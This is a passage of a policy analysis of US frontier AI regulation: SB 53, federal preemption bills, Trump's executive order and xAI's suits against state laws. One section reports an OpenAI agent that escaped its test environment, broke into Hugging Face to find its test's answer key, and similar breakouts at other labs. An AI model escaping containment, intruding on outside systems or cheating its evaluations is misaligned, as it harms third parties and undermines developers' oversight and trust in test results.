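The first prominent accusation came within six weeks, in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to prevent them from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said the model had reached the high-risk threshold but OpenAI did not appear to have added the safeguards before release.

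OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework (Fortune, 2026). The company admitted that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify what it meant in the safety report published with the model. Under OpenAI's interpretation, a high cybersecurity rating was not enough to trigger the extra safeguards.

This dispute shows the weakness of letting companies write the rules that bind them. OpenAI wrote an unclear sentence, released a model that arguably breached it, and explained the sentence in a document issued alongside that model. SB 53 excuses false statements made reasonably and in good faith, but not a failure to follow the framework. If the attorney general sued, a court would have to decide what the sentence meant, and it might be reluctant to penalise a company for a reasonable reading of ambiguous words.

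A more serious test came in July 2026, when OpenAI was evaluating the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. An agent running on them escaped its test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answer key to its test. A letter published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026) cites Hugging Face's count of more than 17,000 attacker actions. According to the letter, OpenAI only realised that its models were responsible after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI.

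California said that the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, Pho reported. This follows from the law's definition, since no deaths or injuries were reported and the damage was far below $1 billion. The deception clause comes closest to applying, but it requires a model to deceive its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, and breaking out through a software flaw is not necessarily deception. OpenAI disclosed the event voluntarily. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts days later, and none of these events triggered the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

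SB 53 therefore did not cover a widely publicised case in which a developer lost control of its models. The law's supporters could reply that a threshold low enough to catch every escape might overwhelm a small state office with minor reports. But this case was a multi-day intrusion into another company, and SB 53 would not have required a report even if OpenAI had kept it secret. According to Pho, Wiener thinks Newsom should have signed the original bill.

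States without frontier laws reacted more forcefully. On 3 August the attorneys general of 15 states, including Texas, Florida and Pennsylvania, told OpenAI in a letter that it might have violated state and federal law, including consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes. They told the company to preserve its records and to stop evaluations that prompt models to attempt advanced hacking until it could show it could run them responsibly. The letter is not binding, but a lawsuit could follow. General laws that predate frontier AI may therefore give states more leverage over a case like this than SB 53 does.

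On 21 August OpenAI, which had once opposed SB 53, became the first major developer to ask California to strengthen it, according to Constantin. OpenAI wants the law to cover models that are still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. The monitoring duty would cover conduct that could bypass an outside company's security controls and compromise its confidential information, which probably would have included the Hugging Face intrusion. It would not cover a model that escaped its test environment but moved only through its developer's own systems, unless the deception clause applied.

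As of November 2026, California still had to decide which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how to sort incoming information about incidents, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026). The report urged the state to make sure that it receives enough information about serious incidents. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and governor an anonymised annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed. The summary could be very short if even an attack on another company does not count as an incident.

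## Attempts in Congress to override state AI laws

An act of Congress is the surest way to displace the three state frontier laws. Members of Congress and the White House have proposed several versions since May 2025, but none had become law by early December 2026.

Each version depends on four choices: which state laws it overrides, how long it lasts, whether the federal standard is a floor or a ceiling, and what duties companies take on in exchange. The choices affect each other. A state that loses its own law will look closely at what replaces it, and a company that accepts federal audits will want some relief from state laws in return.

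| Attempt | State laws covered | Length | Stricter state rules | Federal duties in exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget bill, May to July 2025 | Nearly all laws aimed at AI | Ten years, later five | Suspended | None |
| Defence bill, late 2025 | No agreed text | No agreed text | Displaced | No agreed text |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Laws on developing AI, and some others | No end date | Displaced | Few |
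| House draft, June 2026 | Laws "specifically regulating the development" of models | Three years | Displaced | Safety frameworks, audits, incident reports, whistleblower protection |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Disclosure, outside audits and incident reports on catastrophic risk | No end date | Displaced in those areas | Much the same, without whistleblower protection; emergency orders |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | State AI laws; no published text | Not known | Displaced | Duty of care; federal power to block a release |
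| Trahan's revision and the SAFE AI Act outline, November 2026 | None that are stronger | Not applicable | Kept | Federal rules as a minimum |

### The ten-year moratorium

House Republicans put a moratorium on state AI laws into the president's budget bill, which the House passed by 215 votes to 214 on 22 May 2025. The moratorium would have barred states and local governments for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. It exempted laws that made AI easier to deploy and general laws that treated AI like other technology. It would have suspended existing laws as well as new ones, and it included no federal safety rules to replace them.

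A budget bill can pass the Senate with a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes, but its provisions must be mainly about the budget. A plain ban on state AI laws would probably have failed that test. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, rewrote the ban as a funding condition that required states to pause their AI laws if they wanted part of a new $500 million federal fund. Opponents thought the wording also put states' shares of an existing $42 billion broadband programme at risk, which Cruz's office denied. Because a funding condition is formally voluntary, it would also have avoided the rule that Congress may not issue orders to state governments.

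Opposition came from both parties. Forty attorneys general signed a letter against the House version, and 17 Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, urged the Senate to drop it. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wanted to preserve her state's law restricting AI imitations of musicians. She briefly agreed with Cruz on a five-year version with exemptions, then abandoned the deal. Early on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause. Cruz and other supporters of the clause voted for removal once they saw that they would lose, so the margin overstates the opposition.

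The large AI companies disagreed about the moratorium. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told senators in May that it would be hard to comply with 50 different sets of rules. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were pressing for the moratorium. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed it in the New York Times, arguing that ten years was far too long for a technology changing so fast and that Congress should pass a federal transparency standard instead.

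A few days after the vote, Phillips-Robins and Singer (2025) wrote in *The State of State AI Law* that states could now either create the patchwork of laws that the moratorium's supporters feared or converge on principles that might become a national standard. The three frontier laws that followed are close to the second outcome, and later federal bills borrowed heavily from them.

### The defence bill and the White House framework

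In November 2025 Trump called for a single federal standard, and Republican leaders tried to include preemption in the annual defence bill. Thirty-six attorneys general wrote to oppose the idea. Some Republicans wanted to leave states free to protect children and prevent fraud, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. The leaders never published an agreed text, and in early December they gave up the attempt.

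Trump signed his order against state AI laws days later. The order directed his advisers to draft a bill, and in March 2026 the White House released a framework as a template for Congress. The framework would stop states from regulating AI development and from penalising developers when other people use their models to break the law. States would keep general laws against fraud and harm to children, their zoning powers over data centres, and control of their own use of AI. The White House wanted no new federal regulator for AI, so frontier developers would have escaped most state duties without taking on many federal ones.

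No single bill contained the whole framework. Blackburn offered a rival version with strict protections for children, according to The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, preferred to pass the framework in separate bills and leave child safety for later.

### The June draft

Obernolte worked on frontier-model legislation with Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. On 4 June 2026 they released a 269-page discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). It was the first serious attempt to trade preemption for federal safety rules.

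The draft would bar states and local governments from keeping or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Development means what a developer does before deployment, including training a model and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. States would keep general laws, common-law remedies such as product liability, and rules on anything that happens "upon or after" deployment. The ban would end after three years unless Congress renewed it.

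In exchange, large frontier developers would have to publish and follow safety frameworks, report critical safety incidents, and hire private verifiers to audit them twice a year. Unlike the auditors under Illinois's act, the verifiers would also judge whether a company's protections were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license the verifiers, and its budget would rise from $15 million to $100 million a year. The draft would also protect whistleblowers.

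Some of these duties are stronger than California's. A critical safety incident would include any loss of control of a frontier model, even if no one died or was injured, so OpenAI would probably have had to report July's intrusion into Hugging Face. Each day of a continuing violation would count as a separate violation, with a penalty of up to $1 million. A company that broke the audit rules for 30 days could therefore owe $30 million, whereas SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation.

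State attorneys general could sue to enforce the federal rules if they opted in. But if the US attorney general sued, state attorneys general could not bring a new case over the same violation until the federal one ended, and any state case already under way would pause. A federal government that wanted to protect a company could file a weak case to delay a strong state one.

The sponsors avoided saying they were abolishing the three frontier laws. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, described those laws as "federalized" and used "preempt" only for two others, both in California: one that makes developers publish training data summaries, and part of one on watermarking AI-generated content. Roll Call pointed out that the draft makes no such distinction. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) also concluded that the wording could preempt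 all three frontier laws.

The draft had sponsors and opponents in both parties. House Democrats' commission on AI rejected it within hours, and unions and consumer advocates also objected, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Some industry groups opposed it too, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, and Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, ruled out preemption.

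Safety groups liked many of the duties but objected to the preemption that came with them. Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would make federal rules a ceiling on state legislation instead of a floor. His group had already run advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

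The draft's three-year ban is much shorter than a ten-year one, but three years is a long time in AI development. The verifiers' audits would also end after three years. If Congress then failed to act, states could regulate development again, but the audits that had justified the ban would have ended.

### The FRONTIER Act

Three Republicans and three Democrats, including Obernolte and Trahan, introduced a revised bill, H.R. 9925, on 23 July. Trahan's office quoted one of the sponsors, the Indiana Republican Erin Houchin, on an advanced AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week.

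*The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) narrows the preemption clause to three "covered subject areas": what developers disclose about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how they handle it, and incident reporting. California's rules on training-data summaries and watermarks have other purposes, so they would mostly survive. The bill would preempt fewer state laws than the June draft, but it drops the three-year limit, so the preemption would last until Congress changed the law.

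The duties rise with a company's size, as the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out:

- Any frontier developer must publish a report when it deploys a new frontier model and must report critical safety incidents.
- A developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over 36 months must also publish and follow a safety framework, pay for a yearly compliance audit and register with the government.
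- A developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending must also keep a licensed verifier, which continually assesses whether its protections are adequate.

These thresholds would leave a gap. A developer that earns $600 million a year and has spent $800 million on AI over three years counts as large in California, so it must publish a safety framework. The federal bill would not require one, but would probably stop California from doing so. A start-up with $60 million in revenue and $2 billion in spending would be covered by the federal framework rule but not by California's. The bill would let the government raise the thresholds by rule, including the 10^26-operation line, but not lower them if companies learn to train dangerous models with less computing.

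The bill also lets the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last 45 days. The developer could ask the department for a hearing, where the government would have to justify the order, but ordinarily could not challenge it in court until a final order followed. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, about six times the daily cost of leaving $3 billion of chips idle, so a developer would have a strong financial reason to obey.

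The same section would bar federal officials, including the president, from restricting a frontier model by any other route on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. That might have prevented the government from using export controls against Anthropic in June 2026, but only if it had acted on that ground.

The narrower preemption won over some critics. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group that had criticised the draft, backed the bill, according to the office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The office's *What They're Saying* collected praise from safety groups and from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", but thought it would be hard to pass. None of the endorsements came from a frontier developer.

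Several supporters still wanted changes. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which works on auditing AI companies, asked that state laws stay in force until their federal replacements are ready. The concern is reasonable because the preemption clause has no delayed start, while the government would have 180 days to write its main rules and might miss the deadline. A new under secretary of commerce would write the rules, and *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* pointed out that the bill creates this office in one line of its definitions. California might lose its framework rule months before the federal replacement is written.

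*Congress Moves at Tech Pace* pointed out that the bill no longer included the whistleblower protections. An employee could report an incident to the government under the bill, but no federal rule in it would stop the company from firing them for doing so. It also described displacing state laws as risky when courts might strike down parts of the federal replacement. Americans for Responsible Innovation judged that the bill improved on the draft but still needed critical changes (*FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, 2026).

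In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by his office, Rep. Jay Obernolte argued that companies needed clear rules and that a uniform standard would prevent a patchwork of state laws. Because the three state frontier laws are still so similar, a permanent federal ceiling would mainly spare companies the risk that a fourth state passes a different one. It would also prevent states from responding first to new dangers, as California did on transparency.

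### The Senate draft

In September the Senate Republican leader, John Thune, was working with Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, on a bill with stronger federal powers. According to Stan, who relayed Reuters's reporting, it would give developers of the most advanced models a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws.

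A duty of care could do more than a transparency rule, because a company that honestly publishes a weak safety plan can still breach that duty. How much more depends on who may sue and what a court must find, but the negotiators had published no text. They had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to test their models.

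Cruz cancelled a committee session on AI before the August recess to concentrate on child safety, but said in September that he might hold one. On 16 September, Trahan and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, led members of both parties in urging House leaders to act immediately, according to *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026).

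### November's move to a floor

In November 2026 Trahan revised her provisions to make the federal standard a minimum, so that stronger state laws would stay in force. An outline for another bill, the SAFE AI Act, takes the same approach.

A federal floor would meet Carson's main objection and prevent a gap while the government writes its rules. Companies would gain less from it, because they would take on federal duties and still face new state laws. A developer that wanted uniformity might therefore prefer no federal law. A floor also needs a workable test of which state laws are stronger. If federal law required incident reports within 72 hours, California's 15-day deadline would plainly be weaker, but a state law with a slower deadline and a wider definition of an incident would be harder to rank.

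Some privacy advocates would reject preemption in any form. The Electronic Privacy Information Center has contested every federal move since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

### What would survive under each version

Suppose Congress had enacted one of the three House versions on 1 January 2027, and a state had passed a law stricter than SB 53 later that year. The imagined law has four rules. Developers must tell the state within 24 hours if a model escapes its test environment. They must hire a state-approved auditor. Before training a model, they must build in a way to shut it down completely, as California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required. And they may not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of killing more than 100 people, a rule that Phillips-Robins and Singer found in the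 RAISE Act as New York's legislature first passed it.

| State rule | June draft | July bill | November revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53: publish a safety framework | Mostly displaced | Displaced, unless the word "new" saves it | Stands where stronger |
| SB 53: report on each new model at release | Disputed | Displaced, unless "new" saves it | Stands where stronger |
| SB 53: report incidents | Displaced before release, disputed after | Displaced, unless "new" saves it | Stands where stronger |
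| SB 53: protect whistleblowers | Disputed | Stands | Stands where stronger |
| Imagined law: report test escapes in 24 hours | Displaced | Displaced | Stands |
| Imagined law: use a state-approved auditor | Displaced for work before release | Displaced | Stands |
| Imagined law: build in a shutdown before training | Displaced | Outside the clause | Stands |
| Imagined law: no release at unreasonable risk | Disputed | Outside the clause | Stands |

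The disputes over the June draft come from the line it draws between development and deployment. SB 53 requires a transparency report when a company releases a model, and the draft preserves state rules on activities "upon or after" deployment, so California could argue that this duty survives. The hypothetical ban on unsafe releases raises a similar argument, since it would also apply at release. But the draft counts deciding whether a model is safe enough to deploy as part of development, so a court could reasonably rule either way.

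The draft is just as unclear about internal use. Most of it defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, but the preemption section defines it as making the model "available for use" and doesn't mention third parties. A state could argue that a company deploys a model by giving it to its own staff, which would preserve state rules on internal use. The drafters may not have intended this.

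The main problem in the July bill is the word "new". States could not adopt or enforce a law that "imposes new substantive obligations" on developers in the covered areas. If "new" means passed after the federal act, SB 53 would remain in force and only later laws would be preempted. If it means additional to the federal duties, California could keep enforcing the parts of SB 53 that match federal law. The sponsors' summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the clause's targets, which suggests that they intended neither reading. Judges give more weight to a statute's words than to a sponsor's summary, so they could read the clause more narrowly than the sponsors intended.

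The July bill also leaves considerable room for strict state laws. The clause covers outside audits, incident reports and disclosures such as safety reports, so it would not stop a state from requiring a shutdown switch. A state could also ban unsafe releases, provided it did not make developers obtain its approval first, because the clause bars state certification as a condition of release.

Developers would challenge such a ban as an obstacle to Congress's purpose. They could argue that Congress had chosen to weigh a model's benefits against its risks, and that a state may not strike a different balance. This kind of argument succeeded in the Honda airbag case and failed in the Mazda seatbelt case.

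Under the June draft, states could resume enforcing the displaced rules from January 2030 unless Congress renewed the ban or the states had repealed the rules. The July bill would not allow states to resume enforcement.

### Money and the elections

Companies and their backers have also spent heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a group of political committees that favours light national rules, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block* reported that the group planned to spend many millions to keep Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act, out of Congress. Meta set up its own committee to support friendly candidates in state races. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who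 favour AI safeguards.

This spending is clearer evidence of what some donors wanted than of what they achieved. Brockman's donations also supported somewhat different aims from OpenAI's policy, since the company had endorsed the state frontier laws as the model for a national standard.

Democrats will control both chambers when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. Cruz will lose the chair of the Commerce Committee and Thune will no longer set the Senate's agenda, so a moratorium on state AI laws that offers nothing in return now has very little chance of passing. A federal safety standard has a better chance. Smith expected the patchwork of state laws to survive the midterms but thought the elections could lead to a federal standard and tougher oversight.

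Democrats disagree about preemption. Three of them sponsored the FRONTIER Act seven weeks after their party's own commission rejected the draft it was based on. Democrats will also still need Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate and to override any veto. Republicans, and companies that want uniform rules, have less reason to support a bill that leaves stricter state laws in place. The most likely compromise may be a bill that bars stricter state laws on only a few subjects, as in the July bill, with stricter federal duties and a delay in preemption until those duties take effect.

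In early December, LegiScan listed no action on H.R. 9925 after its referral to two House committees on 23 July. Unless Congress passes the bill before 3 January, it will expire and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

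## Overriding state AI laws without Congress

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, days after Republican leaders gave up on preempting state AI laws through the defence bill. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so this one relies on lawsuits, grant conditions and possible new federal rules. A year later the administration had not won a court ruling against any state AI law, but Colorado had rewritten the one law that the order criticised by name.

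### The order, part by part

*Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) calls for a preemption bill, and that request led to the White House framework of March 2026. Its other parts rely on powers that the executive branch already has or claims to have.

| Part of the order | Legal lever | Deadline | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
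| AI Litigation Task Force | Lawsuits against states | 10 January 2026 | Set up on 9 January; the Justice Department has joined one company's suit and backed another |
| Commerce Department's list of "onerous" state laws | None of its own; it triggers other parts | 11 March 2026 | No public sign of it |
| Conditions on broadband money | Control over unspent federal grants | 11 March 2026 | No state known to have lost money |
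| Conditions on other grants | Agencies' discretion over who gets them | None | No state known to have lost money |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) disclosure standard | A new federal rule | 90 days after the list | The clock has not started |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) statement | The federal ban on deceptive business practices | 11 March 2026 | Proposed on 1 July |

The attorney general's memo *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026) draws the group's members from several Justice Department offices, including the Solicitor General's and the Civil Division. They are to challenge state laws that unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, are preempted by existing federal regulations, or are "otherwise unlawful". The last phrase allows challenges on any other legal ground. The memo gives them no new legal powers, since the department could already sue states.

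The Commerce Department's list had to include, at a minimum, state laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs" and laws that might violate the First Amendment by forcing companies to disclose information. The broadband conditions apply to states on the list, and the FCC's deadline runs from the list's publication, so both have stalled without it. But the Task Force can sue without waiting for the list.

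The administration has not explained the delay. A published list would give states something to challenge in court, and it would force officials to decide whether SB 53 is onerous. They may have been unsure about that from the start. Bullock compared the order with a draft leaked in November 2025. The draft criticised SB 53 by name and called fears of catastrophic risk "purely speculative", while the signed order mentions neither. He still thought the administration would probably target SB 53.

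The broadband money comes from the $42 billion programme that also featured in the fight over the 2025 moratorium. The order targets "non-deployment" funds, which states had planned to spend on something other than building networks and which are estimated at more than $21 billion, about half of the total. A state allocated $740 million might therefore have about $370 million at stake, if its non-deployment share is typical.

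Congress set the formula for dividing this money and did not say that Commerce could withhold it over AI laws. The order links the two on the grounds that a patchwork of AI rules threatens broadband construction. Bullock found this hard to take seriously, and it is difficult to see how a safety report from OpenAI would slow cable-laying in Arkansas. But states might still lose in court, because the broadband statute lets judges overturn Commerce's decisions about this money only for corruption, fraud or similar misconduct, and not under the usual rule against arbitrary agency action. States would have to argue that Commerce had gone outside the statute altogether, or that the condition was unconstitutionally coercive.

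States have some reason to hope they could win in court. In November 2025, a federal court in Rhode Island ruled that the Transportation Department could not make its grants depend on states' help with immigration enforcement. States might have a better chance of challenging conditions on agencies' discretionary funding, which totals roughly $250 billion or more a year, because the broadband statute's limits on lawsuits do not apply to it. However, some agencies have very wide discretion over how they award this money.

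The threat is weakest against the states that matter most to frontier developers. Bullock quoted two conservative commentators who warned that small, rural, Republican-led states need the broadband money, while California and New York can do without it and keep their laws.

The FCC's part was aimed most directly at laws like SB 53, because it would create a federal reporting standard for AI models that overrides conflicting state standards. The commission needs authority from Congress to do that, but the Communications Act lets it regulate telecommunications services, and AI models are not telecommunications services. Lawrence Spiwak, who supports preemption and whose paper Bullock cites, called the attempt "a Quixotic exercise in futility".

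The FTC issued its statement nearly four months late, and only as a proposal. It argued that an AI company deceives consumers if it distorts a model's answers to serve an undisclosed ideological aim, and that federal law overrides a state law where the two conflict (FTC, 2026). It accepted comments until 31 July and seems not to have adopted a final version since.

### From a state law to an injunction

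If the Justice Department wanted to stop California from enforcing SB 53, it would seek a preliminary injunction, a court order that suspends enforcement while the case goes on. Getting one takes several steps, and the suits so far have failed at different steps.

1. Choose a law that a court might strike down. Bullock expected the Task Force to have slim pickings. A company burdened by a state law that federal rules clearly displaced could have sued without the government's help, and in December 2025 he knew of no such suit against the most prominent AI laws.
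2. Find someone entitled to sue. The federal government can sue a state when it claims that federal law displaces the state's. It is on weaker ground when the right at stake belongs to a company, as free speech does, so it usually needs a company to go first. Few frontier developers have volunteered. OpenAI has endorsed the approach that California, New York and Illinois share. xAI is the exception, and it brought all three of the suits described in this section.
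3. Sue at the right time. Minnesota banned tools that turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, xAI waited nearly three months after the law was signed, then asked for an emergency order three days before it took effect. The judge refused, writing that the delay "suggests that harm is not immediate".
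4. Show that the challenge will probably succeed. xAI failed here in California, where it sued over the state law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. On 5 March 2026 a judge refused an injunction and criticised the company for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals", as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reported.
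5. Show that waiting would do irreparable harm and that an injunction serves the public interest. The Minnesota judge found against xAI on both points on 4 September and did not decide whether the ban violated the First Amendment. xAI appealed the same day.
6. Keep the injunction. The state can appeal. Its legislature can also rewrite the law, and then much of the case may have to start again.

SB 53 would be hard to challenge at the fifth step, because by December 2026 developers had been subject to it for eleven months. The New York and Illinois frontier laws take effect on 1 January 2027, so a company that wants to block them has little time left to act without appearing to have delayed.

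The Justice Department supported xAI in its fight over Minnesota's nudify ban, according to Constantin's *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (2026). The choice was surprising because the White House had said it would not target state laws that protect consumers and children. The order exempts child-safety laws only from the bill it asks for, and Bullock had warned that the exemption would not bind the Task Force.

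No federal suit against California, New York or Illinois over their frontier laws was publicly known by early December. The only case described here against any of the three states is xAI's, which concerns training data.

### xAI's suit against Colorado

Colorado's SB 24-205, passed in 2024, covered AI used in decisions such as mortgage lending, student admissions and hiring. It required companies that built or used these systems to keep extensive records and to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unlawful differences in how a system treated or affected people based on race, sex and similar characteristics.

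Colorado's own leaders disliked the law. Governor Jared Polis signed it and within weeks joined a public letter about its problems. In August 2025 Phil Weiser, the attorney general who would have to enforce it, called it "really problematic", according to xAI's later complaint (2026). A special session that month postponed the law to 30 June 2026 without changing its content. On 17 March 2026 the governor's working group published a draft replacement that dropped the duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination, Rocky Mountain Voice reported.

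xAI sued Weiser on 9 April. It made six constitutional claims, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*, most of them about free speech and equal protection. HR Dive (2026) also listed claims about interstate commerce and due process.

On 24 April the Justice Department moved to join the case on xAI's side. Bloomberg Law's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* called this the administration's first step in court to limit states' power over AI. In its announcement, the Justice Department (2026) argued that Colorado was violating the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. The law required companies to prevent unintended differences in outcomes between groups and exempted some discrimination intended to increase diversity or redress past wrongs.

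Weiser did not fight for the law. He and xAI agreed to suspend it, and on 27 April a magistrate judge, Cyrus Chung, approved the arrangement. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) has three main terms:

- Weiser may not penalise or even investigate any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction.
- xAI must make that request within 28 days of the state's final rules.
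- The same protection covers any replacement law passed in the 2026 session.

The wording does not limit the protection to xAI, so other companies benefit too. Because the parties agreed, Chung did not have to rule on the constitutional claims.

The legislature passed the replacement, SB 26-189, before its session ended in May. According to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked*, it relies mainly on giving people notice and takes effect on 1 January 2027, the deadline for Weiser to finish the rules. The law firm expected xAI and the Justice Department to challenge the new law as well. But the Electronic Privacy Information Center's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* pointed out that many of the provisions xAI had attacked were gone, which may leave a court with little or nothing to decide.

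In late October the rules were still in draft, and business groups asked for more time to comply. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, expected the final version shortly before the law takes effect. If Colorado adopted its rules on 15 December, xAI's request would be due by 12 January. If the court then ruled on 1 April, Weiser could not act on any violation committed up to 15 April, so companies could ignore the law for its first three and a half months without risking a state penalty. Weiser's department has also said it will at first concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations".

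### The theories against Colorado's law and SB 53

**Interstate commerce.** The order lists this ground first, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz made the same argument in September 2025. SB 53 treats Californian and outside developers alike, so to strike it down on this ground a court would have to find that its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its benefits to Californians. That would be hard to show because the largest developers were already publishing safety plans before the law required them. The law therefore adds little burden for them, even if a challenger could argue that it also adds little benefit.

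A judge would also have to overrule the legislature on whether the law makes people safer. The Supreme Court left a little room for this argument in *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023). But in *Pike*, the case on which the argument rests, the Court distinguished safety laws, saying states had long had a recognised role in that area.

The interstate commerce claim against Colorado's 2024 law is a little stronger because the law's duties were heavier. To uphold it, the court would still have to treat protection from discrimination in loans and jobs as a minor benefit. The Justice Department's announcement did not mention interstate commerce.

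The president's policy of a "minimally burdensome" approach to AI is not a law, so a judge could not strike down California's SB 53 merely for departing from it. A challenger would need to show that SB 53 conflicts with a federal statute or a valid regulation, and Congress has passed no statute on frontier safety.

The FTC's proposal tries to fill this gap for laws like Colorado's. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the FTC reasons that AI companies have led users to expect answers that serve the users' own aims. In its view, a company that secretly steers answers towards some other goal deceives those users, so a state law that requires such steering conflicts with the federal ban on deception.

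A court could accept most of this and still uphold Colorado's law. Bullock noted that the 2024 version prohibited only discrimination that was already unlawful and did not require a model to say anything false. The FTC also accepts that a company can avoid deceiving users by clearly disclosing what its model is designed to do, so a company could obey both Colorado and the FTC. The agency would then have to argue more broadly, as Arnold & Porter thought it might, that state pressure makes hidden distortion more likely and so obstructs the purpose of federal law. But federal civil-rights law puts similar pressure on employers and lenders.

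As far as Bullock could tell, the FTC has never used its ban on deception to displace a state civil-rights or consumer law. Under President Biden it took almost the opposite view, that selling a racially biased algorithm could itself break federal law. A group of State Attorneys General (2026) urged the commission to drop the proposal, objecting to what they saw as its premise that AI outputs are inherently neutral and reliable. Stateline pointed out that Colorado had already repealed the provision the FTC objected to, though the proposal also criticises Colorado's new law on the ground that a developer might be liable when its customers discriminate.

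None of this affects SB 53 much, because it requires companies to publish and follow safety plans but does not require them to change a model's answers.

The free-speech argument against SB 53 is probably the strongest, because the law makes companies speak. Courts usually let states require companies to disclose factual, uncontroversial information about a product, but they are stricter when a state makes a company give its opinion on a disputed subject. In a 2024 case brought by X, Musk's social network, the federal appeals court that covers California relied on this distinction when it blocked parts of a state law that made social-media companies report how they handled hate speech and misinformation.

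To block SB 53, a judge would have to accept that assessing whether a model could contribute to 50 deaths is more like giving an opinion about hate speech than like printing a warning label. Reasonable judges could disagree, since these assessments involve a lot of judgement. xAI's loss in its challenge to a training-data law counts against the argument, but that law mostly requires companies to disclose facts, and the ruling was preliminary.

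In Colorado, xAI argued that developing a model is a form of expression. For this argument to succeed, a court would have to accept that claim and also find that the state was regulating the message rather than the decision about someone's mortgage. The second point looks harder to establish. The argument is also awkward for the administration, because if a model's answers are its developer's protected speech, the FTC has much less room to punish a developer for ideological answers. Arnold & Porter expected companies to make this objection.

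**Equal protection.** The Justice Department chose this theory in Colorado, perhaps partly because it did not need a claim of its own. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets the attorney general join a private equal-protection suit over race or sex if the case is of general public importance.

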